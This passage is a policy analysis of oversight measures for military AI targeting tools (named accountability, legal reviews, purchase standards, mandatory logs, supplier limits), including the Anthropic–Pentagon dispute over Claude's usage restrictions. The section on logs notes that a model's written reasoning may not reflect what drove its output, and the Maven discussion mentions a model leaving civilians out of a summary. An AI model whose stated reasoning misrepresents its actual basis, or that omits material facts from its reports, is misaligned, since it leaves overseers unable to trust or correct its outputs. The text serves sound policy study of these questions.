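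Naming someone costs little, but it can be unfair. An officer who approves 50 strikes in a shift based on a model's summaries is easy to blame for the model's mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The rule would work better if it named two people. The approving officer would answer for the decision, and a more senior official would answer for the tool's testing, the state of its data and the number of requests sent to each approver. GSA's rules for bots already separate the roles of sponsor and custodian in a similar way.

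Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want an operator to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. This would take far more staff time. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, 20-minute reviews at three stages before each strike would occupy 43 people for eight hours a day. A large command could find that many people, but the reviews would use up some of the labour that the software had saved. Commanders who want more targets per day would probably object.

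### Legal review of decision-support tools

The same memo proposes a mandatory legal review of decision-support tools as a "means or method of warfare". A review would help catch tools that people use for purposes they were not tested for. For instance, a lawyer could ask for the vision model's false-alarm rate in cities, and approve the model for choosing where to point a drone but not for nominating targets.

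Reviewing everything would be impractical, since staff built more than 100,000 agents in a few weeks and most of them probably draft emails. If 40 of the 378 reported uses can influence a decision to use force and each review takes a lawyer 15 working days, the reviews would take 600 days, or a year's work for about three lawyers. If developers release an important update to each of the 40 every 90 days and every update needs a complete new review, the total rises to 2,400 days a year, or about 11 lawyers. A short recheck for minor updates would reduce this considerably.

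An administration that blames "undue bureaucracy" for slow adoption is likely to object to the delay caused by legal reviews. The objection is reasonable if lawyers take a year to clear a tool that helps find civilians. A deadline for each review would address much of this objection, and commanders could use a tool for low-risk tasks while they wait. The more serious weakness is that lawyers can only work with the available test results. If a supplier provides none, lawyers can only discuss the tool's intended purpose.

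### Purchase standards

Purchase standards would address that lack of evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want DoD-wide requirements that tools resist tampering, follow commanders' intent reliably, and come with a statement of the limits of what can be known about how they produce their outputs. DoD has the most influence over suppliers before it signs a contract.

In a 2026 review, GAO found that officials at DoD and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases because agency policy did not require it. As a result, they were missing chances to reuse good contract terms on data rights and testing. DoD agreed to start collecting these lessons.

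Testing a launcher detector properly is a modest expense for a large program. It takes about 45,000 labelled objects, or 180,000 if testers repeat the work in desert, forest, city and snow. Labelling 180,000 objects at ten seconds each takes 500 hours, and collecting suitable images costs much more. A company with 15 employees might not be able to afford this, so DoD could run the tests itself for small suppliers.

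Suppliers may resist revealing trade secrets, but DoD can ask for test results and notice of changes without asking for the model's inner workings. This would satisfy only part of the Air Force's complaint. The June memorandum also leaves less time for testing, because it tells agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. But it requires agencies to prevent suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, no update should reach Maven before someone can retest it.

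### Mandatory logs

Logs address the failure to learn from mistakes, and they are easy to keep because software can record most of the information automatically. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also keep a model's written reasoning in a form that people can read. This may reveal, for example, that a model identified the workers but rated them unimportant. However, researchers have found that a language model's written reasoning does not always match what influenced its answer, so investigators also need the source documents and the exact output. Some suppliers hide their models' full reasoning from customers, partly to stop competitors from training on it, so DoD would have to negotiate for access.

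The main objections to mandatory logs are that a detailed log would show an enemy how US forces find targets if it leaked, and that it could provide evidence against an officer. Officers who know this may write reasons designed to protect themselves. Restricting access would reduce these risks, but a log that only the responsible command can open is of little use for outside oversight. The Pentagon has still not released its inquiry into Minab, so mandatory logs would need a rule on who outside the command may read them and when.

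### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier can also restrict what customers do with its model, to prevent them from using it for tasks the supplier believes it can't do safely. The best-known attempt led to the dispute between Anthropic and DoD over Claude, the language model that Maven used until 2026.

DoD began using Claude in March 2025 under terms that restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Anthropic's court filing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), DoD asked in September 2025 to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped every restriction except those two. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them too, and it refused. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and DoD ordered its removal within 180 days.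 The decision put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

DoD's argument is about dependability and authority. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. DoD holds that elected leaders and military commanders, bound by law, should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that a soldier in the middle of an operation shouldn't have to wonder whether a company approves of it.

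Anthropic says that Claude is not safe enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law on mass surveillance is outdated. It denies having a remote off-switch and says it can't access, alter or shut down Claude once DoD has deployed it on classified systems. It also argues that DoD punished it for its public views without first giving it a proper chance to respond.

The courts have split because DoD designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation made under the narrower law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted to "make a public example" of the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security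 of government supply chains.

*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the majority's reasoning. The judges held that a company can "manipulate" a product under the law even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and DoD can't keep using an old one indefinitely. They found that DoD had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and similar deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

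Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Krumins (2026) reports in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the case was still open in November. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

The majority is right that a supplier can change a model's behaviour through training, but so can the companies that replaced Anthropic. Unlike them, Anthropic refused the contract term. That is a good reason for DoD to buy from someone else, since no department has to accept terms it considers unworkable, but a weaker reason for a security designation that also affects DoD's contractors. The appeals court has ruled that the law allows such a designation, although Henderson's objection to that reading is serious.

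Supplier limits have two practical weaknesses as a form of oversight. First, they bind only customers who can't go elsewhere, and Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted DoD's demands. Second, a company that sets limits now risks losing the business. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and one of those policies is that no supplier may be able to prevent the use of a system on which US forces depend. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

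Anthropic's two limits would also have done little about the failures of decision support. They did not stop Claude from searching intelligence or summarising reports in Maven, where it could have left out the workers in the warehouse. A supplier could set limits that address this work more directly, such as requiring every estimate of civilian harm to link to its sources. DoD could put the same requirement in its purchase standards, so that it applied to every supplier and did not depend on a company's willingness to enforce it.
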